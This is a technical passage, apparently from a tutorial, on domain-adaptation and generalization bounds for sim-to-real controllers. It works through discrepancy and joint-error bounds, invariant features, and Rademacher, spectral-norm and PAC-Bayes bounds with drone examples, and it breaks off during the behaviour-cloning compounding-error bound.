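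The first and third lines use the triangle inequality. Wherever f is wrong, either f disagrees with f* or f* is wrong too. The second line replaces the target with the source, which changes the rate of disagreement between f and f* by at most the discrepancy, because both belong to F.

The inequality holds for every f in F, including the one chosen in training. Applying it to samples means adding the sampling gap to the training error and an estimation margin to the measured discrepancy. We can estimate the first term from labelled source data and the second from unlabelled states from both distributions, but we cannot estimate the third from either.

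### Two best functions instead of one

Mansour and colleagues replace f* by two functions: f_S, which has the lowest source error in F, and f_T, which has the lowest target error. Their Theorem 8 follows from the triangle inequality through f_T, a move to the source, and the triangle inequality again through f_S:

ε_T(f) ≤ ε_T(f, f_T) + ε_T(f_T)

≤ ε_S(f, f_T) + disc(S, T) + ε_T(f_T)

≤ ε_S(f, f_S) + ε_S(f_S, f_T) + disc(S, T) + ε_T(f_T).

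The printed proof goes through f_S first, so the disagreement between f_S and f_T is measured on the target. Both orders are valid, but only the one above gives the theorem as stated.

The strip example, in which the real starts lie 10 cm further on, gives a numerical case. F again contains the policies "brake if x is above θ", for which the discrepancy is 0.1. Suppose the drone should brake above 0.7 m in the simulator but above 0.6 m in reality, because the real drone is heavier. In both places it should also brake between 0.20 and 0.25 m, where there is a branch, and no threshold policy can do this without braking wrongly elsewhere. Training returns θ = 0.72.

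| Part of the bound | Ben-David and colleagues | Mansour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy on the source | 0.07, against the correct decision | 0.02, against the best source policy |
| Discrepancy | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Remaining terms | Joint error: 0.20 | Disagreement of the two best policies: 0.10; target error of the best target policy: 0.05 |
| Total | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The actual target error is 0.17. The branch adds 0.05 to the error of every sensible policy. The first bound includes this 0.05 three times, once in the source error and twice in the joint error, while the second includes it once. In the extreme case where the class contains only one function, with error e on both the source and target distributions, the first bound is 3e plus the discrepancy and the second is e plus the discrepancy.

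The second bound can be larger than the first. Suppose the correct rule in the simulator is still to brake above 0.7 m, but 99% of real starts are uniform below 0.5 m, where no braking is needed, and the other 1% are at exactly 0.9 m, where braking is wrong. The joint error is only 0.01, because the policy with θ = 0.7 fails only on that 1%. But the best target policy has a threshold of 0.9 m, so it disagrees with the best source policy on 20% of the simulator's states. With a discrepancy of 0.49, the first bound for θ = 0.7 is 0.50 and the second is 0.69.

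### Squared loss

When a controller outputs a number, such as a turning rate, training usually minimises the squared error, which violates the triangle inequality. The squared error between 0 and 1 is 1, as is that between 1 and 2, but between 0 and 2 it is 4. The weaker inequality (a − c)² ≤ 2(a − b)² + 2(b − c)² holds, but using it multiplies the source error in the bound by 4 and the discrepancy by 2.

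Taking square roots is usually better, because the root-mean-square error r does satisfy the triangle inequality. The same three steps give

r_T(f) ≤ r_S(f) + √disc(S, T) + r_S(f*) + r_T(f*).

In the pad example with linear policies, the discrepancy was 0.04, and its square root is 0.2. Every such policy has zero error at x = 0. If the learned slope is 1 and the correct slope is −1, the error at x = 0.1 is exactly 0.2, so the bound cannot be improved here. However, taking the square root enlarges small discrepancies, so a discrepancy of 0.0001 still adds 0.01 to the bound on the root-mean-square error.

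Mansour and colleagues also prove a result for kernel ridge regression, a method that fits a smooth function and penalises its size. They compare the policy fitted to the source sample with the one that the same method would have fitted to a labelled target sample. At every state, the squared errors of these two policies differ by at most

(2κM/ν) · ( κΔ + √(κ²Δ² + 4ν · disc) ),

where ν is the strength of the penalty, κ² the largest value of the kernel, M a limit on outputs and labels, and Δ the root-mean-square difference between the two correct responses on the source sample. The result assumes that the correct target response lies in the class, and a further theorem drops this assumption. Take κ = M = 1, ν = 0.1 and a discrepancy of 0.001. If the correct responses are identical, the limit is 0.4, on a scale where the squared error can reach 4. If they differ by 0.1, it is 4.04, which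 is vacuous. A modest change in the right command does far more damage to this guarantee than the change in the states.

### Narrower discrepancies

The discrepancy in these proofs is a maximum over every pair of functions in F, including policies that fail badly in the simulator and that no training run would return. A *localised* discrepancy takes the maximum only over functions whose source error is at most r. The proofs still hold if the learned policy and the function that links the two distributions both have source error at most r.

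In the braking example, the thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8 have source errors of at most 0.15. Any two of them disagree only inside that interval, where the simulator and reality produce states equally often, so the localised discrepancy at r = 0.15 is 0. The bound through two best functions falls from 0.27 to 0.17, which equals the target error, and the bound through the joint error falls from 0.37 to 0.27. However, localisation requires the linking function to have low source error. A smaller r lowers the discrepancy, but it may exclude the only functions with low target error.

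A *loss-specific* discrepancy weights disagreements the way the loss does. For a controller that outputs a steering angle, the bound can therefore use the pad's discrepancy of 0.04 under squared loss instead of the 1 that applies to braking thresholds. Another variant, the disagreement discrepancy, fixes one of the two functions as the trained policy. All of these improve the second term of the bound but don't solve the problem of the joint error.

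### Opposite actions in the same states

Suppose a technician swaps two wires, so that the real drone turns right when the policy commands left. The drone's sideways offset is uniform on [−1, 1] both in the simulator and in reality. The two state distributions are identical, so the discrepancy, the total variation and the Wasserstein distance are all 0. A policy that steers perfectly in the simulator has a source error of 0 and a target error of 1.

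The bound still holds because of the joint error λ. In each state, any policy is right in exactly one of the two environments, so ε_S(f) + ε_T(f) = 1 for every f, and λ = 1. The bound is therefore ε_T(f) ≤ 0 + 0 + 1, which is true but vacuous.

An engineer could not have found out that λ was 1 from the available data, which are labelled states from the simulator and unlabelled states from reality. These data look the same for this drone and a correctly wired one, but the joint error λ is 1 for this drone and 0 for the other. Any estimate of λ based on these data has the same distribution in both cases, so its average error must be at least ½ for one of the drones, however much data of the same kind the engineer collects.

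Labelled target states would let us put an upper limit on λ, but they would also remove most of the need for the bound. For any function g, λ ≤ ε_S(g) + ε_T(g), and we could use the labels to measure ε_T(g). We could also use them to measure the learned policy's target error directly. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge this. In their experiments, which transfer a classifier of Amazon reviews from one type of product to another, they treat λ as negligible because words of praise mean much the same for books as for kitchenware. They are relying on knowledge of the subject, and the equivalent for a robot would be an argument from physics that one policy can handle both environments.

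A small number of target labels can still be worth combining with source data. The same paper analyses training on a weighted mix of source and target errors and derives the weight that minimises the bound. This weight depends on the VC dimension d and on A, the sum of the discrepancy, its estimation margin and the joint error. With more than about d/A² labelled target examples, it is best to ignore the source data, even if there is an unlimited amount of it. With d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, values close to those in the review experiments, the threshold is about 3,130 examples. If A were 0.1, it would be about 160,000.

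### What no algorithm can guarantee

The bound is only an upper limit, so a large value does not prove that transfer will fail. But *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that, without target labels, no algorithm can guarantee successful transfer unless the two state distributions are similar (a small discrepancy) and some function in the class has low error on both (a small joint error). This holds even if the correct response to each state is the same in both distributions (covariate shift).

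The earlier example, with offsets only to the right in the simulator and only to the left in reality, shows why similarity matters. Suppose two steering rules agree on the right and give opposite commands on the left. If F contains both, the joint error is 0 whichever rule is correct, and covariate shift holds. But both rules fit the source data equally well, so no algorithm can determine which one to use.

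The joint error is also necessary. Suppose the simulator reports positions only in odd millimetres from 1 to 999, and the real sensor only in even millimetres from 2 to 1,000. The correct rule in both environments is to brake at odd positions and not at even ones, so covariate shift holds. Any interval contains nearly the same share of the odd positions as of the even ones, so the discrepancy for threshold policies is only 0.002. But "always brake" is perfect in the simulator and wrong everywhere in reality, and the joint error is 1. Enlarging F to contain all functions reduces the joint error to 0, because F then includes the odd–even rule, but it raises the discrepancy to 1. Large neural networks face the same trade-off, since being able to represent more functions lowers the joint error but raises the discrepancy.

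A popular remedy is to weight each source example by how common its state is on the target. The 2010 paper also warns against this, because two tasks can look identical in the available data even though reweighting greatly improves the result in one and ruins it in the other.

In a follow-up paper, *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner made very strong assumptions about how source and target are related, and also assumed that some function in a small class makes no errors on the target. Even then, the total number of examples required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In the settings where they could nearly match this lower bound, most of the examples could be unlabelled target states, which are easy for a robot to record. But a camera can produce so many different images that a worst-case guarantee of this kind would require too many examples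 without further structure.

### Aligning the features

If the discrepancy is too large, an engineer can try to reduce it through training. *Invariant representation* methods train the first layers of a network to produce features with the same distribution on source and target data, typically by training them so that a second network cannot distinguish the two. The later layers then learn the task from source labels. Together, these steps drive the first two terms of the bound towards zero. However, the joint error now refers to policies that take only the features as input, and it can rise unnoticed.

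*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which aligning the source and target distributions raises the lowest combined error a single rule can achieve on them from 0 to 1. The source is uniform on [−1, 0], and the correct answer is 1 in its upper half and 0 in its lower half. The target is uniform on [1, 2], and the correct answer is 1 in its lower half and 0 in its upper half. A rule that outputs 1 between −½ and 3/2, and 0 elsewhere, is right on both. Adding 1 to every negative input and subtracting 1 from every positive one aligns the two distributions perfectly, since both become uniform on [0, 1]. But the correct answer is now 1 in the upper half for the source and in the lower half for the target, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other, and every rule's two error rates sum to 1.

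A policy that uses perfectly aligned features can't be error-free in both the simulator and reality if an action is correct more often in one than in the other. Suppose braking is right in 10% of simulator states but in 50% of real ones, because the real drone is heavy. With perfectly aligned features, the policy brakes equally often in both. If it makes no errors in the simulator, it brakes in 10% of real states, so it must be wrong in at least 40% of them. For any policy on these features, source and target error add up to at least 0.4.

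Zhao and colleagues proved a lower bound that also covers partial alignment. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence JS, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence that runs from 0 to 1:

ε_S(f) + ε_T(f) ≥ ½ · ( √JS(actions) − √JS(features) )²,

provided that the correct actions differ more between source and target than the features do. In the braking case with perfect alignment, JS(actions) is 0.147 and the bound is 0.07, so the simple counting argument gives much more. In the [0, 1] construction the bound is 0, although the true sum is 1, as the paper points out. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) nevertheless concludes from it that such methods are "fundamentally flawed" when the frequencies of the correct answers differ.

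The 2019 paper also gives an upper bound without λ, which is the sum of the source error, a discrepancy for the class, and the average difference between the two correct responses. The theorem is stated for any class, but the millimetre example contradicts it. In that example the correct responses are identical, the source error of "always brake" is 0 and the discrepancy is 0.002, so the bound is 0.002, but the target error is 1. The argument works if the correct responses belong to the class. Ben-David and colleagues have a similar bound that doesn't need this condition, because it uses the L1 divergence, which covers every event.

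Zhao and colleagues trained invariant features on four pairs of datasets of handwritten and photographed digits, where the digits occur with different frequencies in each dataset of a pair. Accuracy on the target rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source kept rising. This fits the lower bound, although features that match a digit in the source with a different digit in the target could produce the same curve. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) adds that even where adaptation is possible, a learned representation may predict better on the source than on the target.

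### A discrepancy between policies

So far, the states have come from fixed distributions. *Learning Domain Invariant Representations in Goal-conditioned Block MDPs* (Han, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) extends the proof to policies that act over many steps. In a Block MDP, each observation combines a hidden state with irrelevant detail, such as the background of an image, and the state can always be recovered from the observation. The environments differ only in the irrelevant detail. A goal-conditioned policy also receives a goal to reach, and its return J is the discounted probability of being at that goal.

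The error ε(π, π′) between two policies is now the total variation between their action distributions, averaged over observations and goals. The *policy-class discrepancy* d_Π is the largest change in this average, over all pairs of policies in the class Π, when one occupancy replaces another. Let π_G be an optimal policy that ignores the irrelevant detail, and let S_1, …, S_N be the training environments. Then

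J_T(π_G) − J_T(π) ≤ (2γ/(1−γ)) · [ (1/N) · Σ_i ε_{S_i}(π, π_G) + λ + δ + d_Π(ρ̃, ρ_T) ].

The first term in the bracket is the average difference between the learned and the optimal policy in training. The second is the joint error of the policy in Π that comes closest to π_G in training. The third, δ, is the largest policy-class discrepancy between any two training environments. The last term is the policy-class discrepancy between the optimal policy's target occupancy ρ_T and ρ̃, the nearest distribution that is within δ of every training environment. The distributions within δ include all mixtures of the training environments.

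The bracket comes from the same triangle argument as before. The factor in front comes from replacing one policy with the other one step at a time and adding up the effects on all later steps. The short version of the theorem in the main text omits this factor as an inessential constant, but it is 198 at γ = 0.99. Since J cannot exceed 1, the guarantee is informative only if the bracket is below about 0.005.

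The team used the theorem to guide training rather than as a guarantee. They ran the same sequence of actions in three simulated environments with different backgrounds, so that a robot arm passed through nearly the same states in each. They then trained an encoder to give matching observations the same features and to keep different states apart. The table shows errors on four tasks, averaged over seven training runs. Their method builds on Skew-Fit.

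| Task and error | Skew-Fit, new environments | Aligned, new environments | Aligned, training environments | Skew-Fit trained on one environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach: distance of hand | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.067 | 0.055 |
| Door: difference in angle | 0.194 | 0.106 | 0.058 | 0.057 |
| Push: distance of puck | 0.086 | 0.069 | 0.060 | 0.054 |
| Pickup: distance of object | 0.037 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

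Compared with training on a single environment, alignment removed between half and two thirds of the excess error. On the door task, the error in new environments was still nearly twice the training error. When the team aligned features without replaying the same actions, the encoder mixed up different states and the policy learned poorly even in training, much as one would expect from the lower bound for invariant features. Han and colleagues could not measure the last term of their bound, so the experiments support the direction of the theory but do not confirm its numerical values. The theory also assumes that all environments share the same dynamics, so it would cover flying the same drone in a new courtyard but not flying a heavier one.

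### Learning from several sources

The simplest bound for several sources takes the worst case of each term. *Multiple Source Domain Adaptation with Adversarial Learning* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) bounds the target error by the largest source error, plus the largest discrepancy between any source and the target, plus a joint error. Adding a bad simulator to a good one can therefore loosen this bound.

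A mixture of sources may resemble the target better than any single source does. Carranza and Athey (2024), in *Robust Offline Policy Learning with Observational Data from Multiple Sources*, use this for policies that make one decision per case, learned from logged data. Let Q_w(π) be the expected reward of π under a mixture of the sources with weights w, and Q_T(π) its expected reward on the target. *Regret* is the shortfall from the best policy in Π. Their discrepancy is

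D = min_w max_π |Q_w(π) − Q_T(π)|.

Take the weights that attain the minimum, and let π* be the best policy on the target. Moving from the target to the mixture costs at most D for π* and at most D again for the learned policy π, so

regret_T(π) = Q_T(π*) − Q_T(π) ≤ Q_w(π*) − Q_w(π) + 2D ≤ max_w regret_w(π) + 2D.

The bound has no joint error term because D compares rewards as well as states, so D already includes any change in the correct action. For the drone with swapped wires, with a reward of 1 for each correct turn, D is 1 and the bound is at least 2, which is still uninformative. Measuring D requires rewards from the target, the same information that was missing in the earlier bounds. The choice of weights also cannot supply what every source lacks. For example, no mixture of simulators with masses between 0.68 and 0.83 kg contains a 7 kg drone.

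Training can reduce the remaining term, the worst regret over all mixtures. Carranza and Athey do this with an algorithm that alternates between finding the mixture on which the current policies do worst and finding a policy that does well on it. They tested it with three artificial sources, small decision trees and up to 500 training examples. On a target made of 90% of the first source and 5% of each of the others, their policy had low regret, while a policy trained on the first source alone did worse than one trained on all the data pooled. On the first source alone, their policy did worse than the one trained only on that source. These results are averages over three runs. Both targets were exact mixtures of the sources, so D was zero in every test.

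## How the size and smoothness of the network enter the bound

The choice of network class affects every term of the basic bound. A larger class lowers the training error and the joint error, but it raises the discrepancy and widens the sampling gap.

### Fitting random signs

The Rademacher complexity, which appeared above in the margin for an estimated discrepancy, measures how well a set G of functions can fit random signs σ_i of +1 or −1 attached to the n source states:

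R̂(G) = E_σ[ sup_{g ∈ G} (1/n) · Σ_i σ_i g(x_i) ].

Let G contain the losses, between 0 and 1, of the policies in F. With probability at least 1−δ, every f in F then satisfies

ε_S(f) ≤ ε̂_S(f) + 2 · R̂(G) + 3 · √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

Mansour and colleagues put the factor of 2 into the definition of the complexity, so it is missing from their version of the inequality.

For the policies "brake if x is above θ", we can calculate the complexity using a random walk. The walk is the running total of the states' signs, added in order of position from the far end. The best threshold stops the walk at its peak, which is about 0.8√n on average. Dividing by n gives a complexity of about 0.008 for 10,000 states. At δ = 0.05, the sampling gap is at most 0.016 + 0.041, or about 0.06, for every threshold at once.

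The bound is far looser for neural networks. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, trained a network with 600 hidden units to sort 55,000 images of handwritten digits into two groups, after replacing the correct answers with coin tosses. After 120 passes through the data, the network's answers differed from the coin tosses on only 0.7% of the images. For losses of 0 or 1 the complexity cannot exceed ½, and this run shows that it is at least about 0.493. Twice that plus the last term is 1.003, so the bound is vacuous for every network of this architecture, including the one trained on the correct answers, which had a test error of 1.8%.

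Bounds based on the number of parameters are no better. The VC dimension of a network is usually at least its number of parameters, and Dziugaite and Roy point out that 72 hidden units in the first layer are enough to make such bounds vacuous for these images. Each unit has 784 weights, so 72 units have 56,448 weights, which is more than the number of images.

### Norms and margins

The complexity falls if F contains only networks with small weights. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved the best-known bound of this type, for networks that choose one of several classes or commands. It uses the *spectral norm* ‖A‖ of a weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input, and the *margin*, the amount by which the output for the correct command exceeds the next highest output. For a ReLU network with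 weight matrices A_1, …, A_k, the spectral complexity is

R = ( Π_i ‖A_i‖ ) · ( Σ_i ( b_i / ‖A_i‖ )^(2/3) )^(3/2),

where b_i adds up the lengths of the weight vectors of all units in layer i. (The general theorem measures b_i from any reference matrix fixed in advance.) If every input has length at most B, then with high probability, for every margin μ > 0,

ε_S ≤ (share of training examples with margin below μ) + about B·R / (μ√n),

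apart from constants, logarithms and a small term for δ.

The product of norms comes from the proof, which replaces the infinitely many networks in the class with a finite list of representatives. Swapping one layer's matrix for a nearby one on the list causes a small error in that layer's output, and each later layer can multiply this error by its spectral norm. Networks with large norms therefore need a finer list, and a longer list means a higher Rademacher complexity.

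The bound above divides R by the margin so that rescaling the last layer's weights doesn't change it. Multiplying those weights by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any decision. A bound that used the margin alone would shrink tenfold, as *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out. Here R also grows tenfold, so the ratio stays the same.

A small network might have four 64 by 64 matrices, where each unit's weight vector has length 1 and each matrix has spectral norm 2, about what random weights would give. The product of the spectral norms is then 16 and each b_i is 64, so R = 16 × 256 = 4,096. With inputs of length 1, a margin of 1 and 1,000 examples, the second term is about 130. Bringing it below 1 takes about 17 million examples.

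Bartlett and colleagues used their theorem to compare training runs of AlexNet, an image classifier, on small photographs with true labels and with random labels, not to certify an error rate. The product of norms tracked the difference between test and training error closely, but it kept growing after that difference had levelled off. Dividing by the margin removed the growth. The resulting quantity therefore reflects how hard the task is, although its absolute value is useless as a guarantee.

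Dziugaite and Roy computed a related bound for their digit classifier using the path norm, which multiplies the absolute weights along each route from input to output and adds up the products. With ordinary starting weights, the bound was vacuous before training began. With starting weights 400 times smaller, it became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data, before the network was noticeably better than guessing. A strong penalty on the path norm kept the bound below 1, but the training error then stayed at 20% or more. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) still describes VC and Rademacher bounds as often vacuous for modern networks.

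### Richer classes and larger discrepancies

For a rich class of networks, more source data narrows the sampling gap but does not change the trade-off between joint error and discrepancy. Zhao and colleagues also describe this trade-off in their work on learning from several sources.

With the sensor that reports only the midpoint of each millimetre, the discrepancy grows in proportion to k, the number of positions along the one-metre strip at which a policy may switch between braking and not braking. Suppose one policy switches just before each of k midpoints and another just after. They disagree only in k slivers around those midpoints. The simulator almost never produces a position in a sliver, but the real sensor reports one of these midpoints with probability k/1000. No pair of such policies has a larger gap between its disagreement rates in simulation and with the real sensor, so the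 discrepancy is k/1000.

For a single threshold this is 0.001. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units can switch at 1,000 positions of its choice, which raises the discrepancy to 1, the same as the total variation. In general, once a class under 0–1 loss can separate any two regions, every region is one on which some pair of its members disagree, and the discrepancy equals the total variation. If the correct response is the same in both places and the class contains it, the joint error is then 0 and the bound is

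ε_T(f) ≤ ε_S(f) + TV(S, T).

This inequality uses no property of the network. It is vacuous when the total variation distance is 1, which can happen with camera images or a displaced take-off pad.

A limit on smoothness excludes such pairs of policies when the outputs are real numbers. If every network in F has Lipschitz constant at most L and the loss is the absolute difference, the disagreement |f(x) − f′(x)| has Lipschitz constant at most 2L, and duality gives

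disc(S, T) ≤ 2L · W₁(S, T).

For the rounding sensor, W₁ is 0.00025 m, so at L = 1 the discrepancy is at most 0.0005, however many units the networks have. Requiring this smoothness may increase the joint error, since a smooth policy cannot imitate an expert who brakes abruptly.

### Lipschitz constants of a network

The *global* Lipschitz constant of a network holds over all inputs. Each ReLU unit has constant 1 and each matrix has its spectral norm, and constants multiply when functions are chained. Hence

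‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ ‖A_k‖ · … · ‖A_1‖ · ‖x − y‖.

Bartlett and colleagues call this product the network's Lipschitz constant, but it is only an upper bound on the true constant and can exceed it by a factor that grows exponentially with depth. One example is a network whose first layer splits a number x into its positive part max(x, 0) and its negative part max(−x, 0). Each further hidden layer subtracts the parts from each other in both orders and applies ReLU, which gives back the same two parts. The output unit subtracts the negative part from the positive part, so the network returns x and its true Lipschitz constant is 1. The first and last matrices have norm √2 and the others have norm 2, so with ten hidden layers the product is 1,024.

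The product of the norms is exact only if every layer stretches its input as much as it can. In this network, the direction that a matrix stretches most has one positive and one negative entry, but ReLU outputs are never negative, so no input points that way. Still, no bound that uses only the norms can be smaller, because a chain of single units with positive weights reaches the product exactly.

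Using the product in place of the policy's true Lipschitz constant L can make a guarantee unusable. If a loss changes by at most 0.5 per unit of change in the state or the action, its Lipschitz constant as a function of the state alone is at most 0.5 × (1 + L). For W₁ = 0.1, the bound on the shift gap is then 0.1 with the true L of 1, and 51 with the product.

A *local* Lipschitz constant covers only inputs in some region. A ReLU network is linear on each piece of the input space where the same units stay active. Its local constant on a piece is the spectral norm of A_k D_(k−1) A_(k−1) … D_1 A_1, where each D is a diagonal matrix with 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. The global constant is the largest of these values over all the pieces. Checking every piece is infeasible for a large network, because 600 units allow up to 2^600 on–off patterns. Testing many inputs gives only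 a lower bound on the global constant, since the steepest piece may contain none of them. The local constant is easier to compute in a small region, because simple bounds on each unit's input often prove that most units cannot switch.

Suppose a policy commands 0 before a certain point and 3 m/s beyond it, with a ramp 10 cm long in between. Its global Lipschitz constant is 30 per second, so for W₁ = 0.1 m the bound allows the average command to change by 3 m/s, its whole range. But if the starting states are uniform over 10 m and each moves by 10 cm, only 2% of them can touch the ramp, and the average command changes by at most 0.06 m/s. This tighter bound requires a limit on how far each state moves, because W₁ is an average and a value of 0.1 m could mean that 1% of the states moved by 10 m.

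### The PAC-Bayes inequality

Norms and Lipschitz constants treat all networks within a limit alike. PAC-Bayes bounds instead charge a network for how far training moved it. Before seeing the data, choose a distribution P over the weights, called the *prior*. After training, choose another distribution Q, the *posterior*, in any way at all. (This Q is unrelated to the value function, and neither distribution has to come from Bayes' rule.) The predictor draws fresh weights from Q each time it is used. For losses between 0 and 1 and n ≥ 8, with probability at least 1−δ, every Q satisfies

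ε_S(Q) ≤ ε̂_S(Q) + √( ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / (2n) ),

where both errors are averages over weights drawn from Q.

The proof starts with one fixed weight vector w. Let gap(w) be the difference between its source error and its training error. Over the draw of the sample, the average of exp(2n · gap(w)²) is at most 2√n. This also holds on average over w drawn from P, because P does not depend on the sample. By Markov's inequality, the average over P then exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ. The last ingredient is a general inequality for changing from one distribution to another:

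E_Q[φ(w)] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[exp φ(w)].

Setting φ(w) = 2n · gap(w)² gives 2n · E_Q[gap(w)²] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ). Since the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, E_Q[gap(w)] ≤ √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)). This proof fails if the prior P is chosen using the same data.

If P and Q are Gaussians with the same standard deviation τ for every weight, centred on w₀ and w, then

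KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / (2τ²).

With τ = 0.04, moving the weights a total distance of 4 gives a complexity term of 5,000. The number of weights does not appear in this term. A larger τ makes the term smaller but adds more noise to the weights, and the training error stays low only if many networks around w perform nearly as well as w.

With a KL of 5,000 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is 0.20 for 60,000 images but 1.58 for 1,000 training environments, which is vacuous. Getting 0.20 from 1,000 environments would require a KL of about 73. For a controller, n is the number of independent environments rather than time steps, which is why PAC-Bayes bounds for controllers depend on policies that stay very close to their prior.

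### From handwritten digits to language models

Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks with more parameters than training examples, a result that *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) calls a milestone. They trained each network in the ordinary way, then adjusted the mean and variance of every weight to minimise the bound itself. They centred the prior on the random starting weights instead of on zero, which greatly improved the bounds. Shuffling the units of a hidden layer changes the weights but not the function. The starting weights already fix one arbitrary ordering of the units, and a prior centred on zero would add a penalty to the bound for that ordering.

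| | 600 hidden units | Two layers of 1,200 | 600 hidden units, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 471,000 | 2,384,000 | 472,000 |
| KL(Q‖P) | 5,144 | 8,558 | 201,131 |
| Training error of the randomised network | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.112 |
| Test error of the randomised network | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.503 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.161 | 0.223 | 1.352 (square-root term alone) |

Using five times as many parameters raised the bound by only 0.06, whereas training on random labels made it vacuous. The smallest of these bounds was 0.161, which Dziugaite and Roy got from a form of the inequality that is tighter when the training error is near zero. The square-root form would give 0.24. Even so, the bounds are five to six times the test error. A simple bound from held-out images was about 0.03, so an engineer who can spare source data for testing gets a much better guarantee from it.

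Most later progress has come from compression. This approach uses a code fixed in advance and gives each network a prior probability of 2^(−C), where C is the network's coded length in bits. If Q puts all its weight on one network, the KL is C · ln 2. A KL of 5,000 corresponds to about 7,200 bits, or 900 bytes, and a KL of 73 to 105 bits. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) lists a 2022 result that guarantees an error of at most 40.9% for an image classifier on ImageNet, which has a thousand categories. It also lists later bounds for large language models such as LLaMA 2, and notes that most such results hold only for a compressed or randomised version of the network, not the one people use.

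Of these results, the closest to control is for language models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a large update to the model, then trained a second copy to imitate the result using an update of very few numbers, which they rounded. The bound penalises only the size of this compressed update, so the search for a good policy can use any number of parameters. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the measured accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The compressed models kept 84–97% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning.

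Zhu and colleagues exclude environments that change between training and deployment, but they do consider a labelled sample from a different target distribution. If the policy was chosen without using that sample, the bound has no term for the policy's description length, only a Hoeffding margin. The size of the network affects the bound only when the same data are used for both training and certification.

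Other recent work shortens the code or sharpens the inequality. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) encodes a model by its training instead of its weights. A student model generates its own candidate training samples, a stronger teacher model selects among them, and the code records only the selections, which take few bits when the two models nearly agree. The code length does not depend directly on the number of parameters, and the resulting bounds for billion-parameter language models get tighter as model and data grow together. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gets its tightest certificates from an inequality with a parameter that users can optimise without a penalty.

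These codes still use about one bit per parameter for language models trained with the best balance of model size and data, which is small enough for a useful bound only when the training set is enormous. For a robot policy that took a million bits to describe and was trained in 1,000 environments, the square-root term in the bound would be 18.6.

### Very wide controllers

*Mean-Field Generalisation Bounds for Learning Controls in Stochastic Environments* (Baros, Cohen and Reisinger, 2025) shows that a controller's sampling gap can stay small at any network width if training penalises complexity. The paper covers problems in which the controller cannot influence the source of randomness, such as flying an aircraft in wind. The dynamics and costs are known, and the data are n independent recordings of the wind.

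Large networks fail here in a way that image classifiers do not. A flexible policy can identify each training recording from its first few gusts and then choose actions fitted to the rest of that recording. Its training loss can therefore fall below the expected loss of the best policy without access to future wind, and it may do very badly on new wind.

To prevent this, Baros and colleagues train a separate network with one hidden layer for each time step, working backwards from the last. They treat each network as a probability distribution over hidden units, which is the *mean-field* view, and add a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from a fixed distribution. The expected sampling gap is then at most

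(c/n) · (2/α) · E[ (1 + ‖Z‖)^A ], with A ≤ 4H + 14,

where Z is one recording of the wind, α is the strength of the penalty and c is a constant. The number of hidden units does not appear. A weaker penalty loosens the bound and a stronger one makes the policy worse on the training data. Letting α shrink as 1/√n balances the two effects, and both are then of order 1/√n.

At H = 50, the exponent A could be as high as 214, so the bound is far from usable as a numerical estimate, and Baros and colleagues say that it is not sharp. The theorem also requires the cost to be convex in the distribution over hidden units, which holds for linear dynamics with convex costs but is restrictive otherwise. It bounds the average gap over many training sets, whereas the earlier bounds hold with high probability for the particular training set used.

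Their experimental results are much better than the constants in the bound would suggest. In an investment problem, unpenalised training on ten samples gave some gaps as large as 2^200. With the penalty, the gap shrank roughly as 1/n from eight samples onwards and was similar at all widths. In a navigation task of 50 steps around a circular obstacle, they trained on 100 wind recordings and tested on 1,000 new ones. The penalised controller steered most runs close to the target, even through areas it had not visited in training, while the unpenalised one hit the obstacle in at least one of the new recordings.

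The theorem assumes that training and test winds come from the same distribution, as they did in these experiments, so it bounds only the sampling gap. A controller trained on summer winds and flown in winter would need a separate bound on the shift gap.

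## When the policy changes which states it meets

An imitator can shift the distribution even without an outside change, such as a change of season, because the states it visits can drift away from the expert's as soon as it makes a mistake. *Compounding error* is the growth in loss when a mistake leads to states where further mistakes are likely. Published bounds range from no growth with the horizon to exponential growth. Much of the variation comes from what each bound counts as an error.

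### The quadratic bound

*Behaviour cloning* trains a network to predict the expert's actions by supervised learning. Suppose a run has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and the expert π_E is deterministic. Let ε_t be the probability that the learned policy π picks a different action from the expert in the state the expert reaches at step t, and let ε be the average of ε_t over the H steps.

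Now run both policies from the same start with the same random disturbances. Until they first disagree they are in the same state, so the probability that the first disagreement comes at step t is at most ε_t. After that the bound assumes the worst, which is that the learned policy earns nothing for the remaining H − t + 1 steps while the expert earns the maximum. Hence

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ Σ_t ε_t · (H − t + 1) ≤ H · Σ_t ε_t = H²ε.

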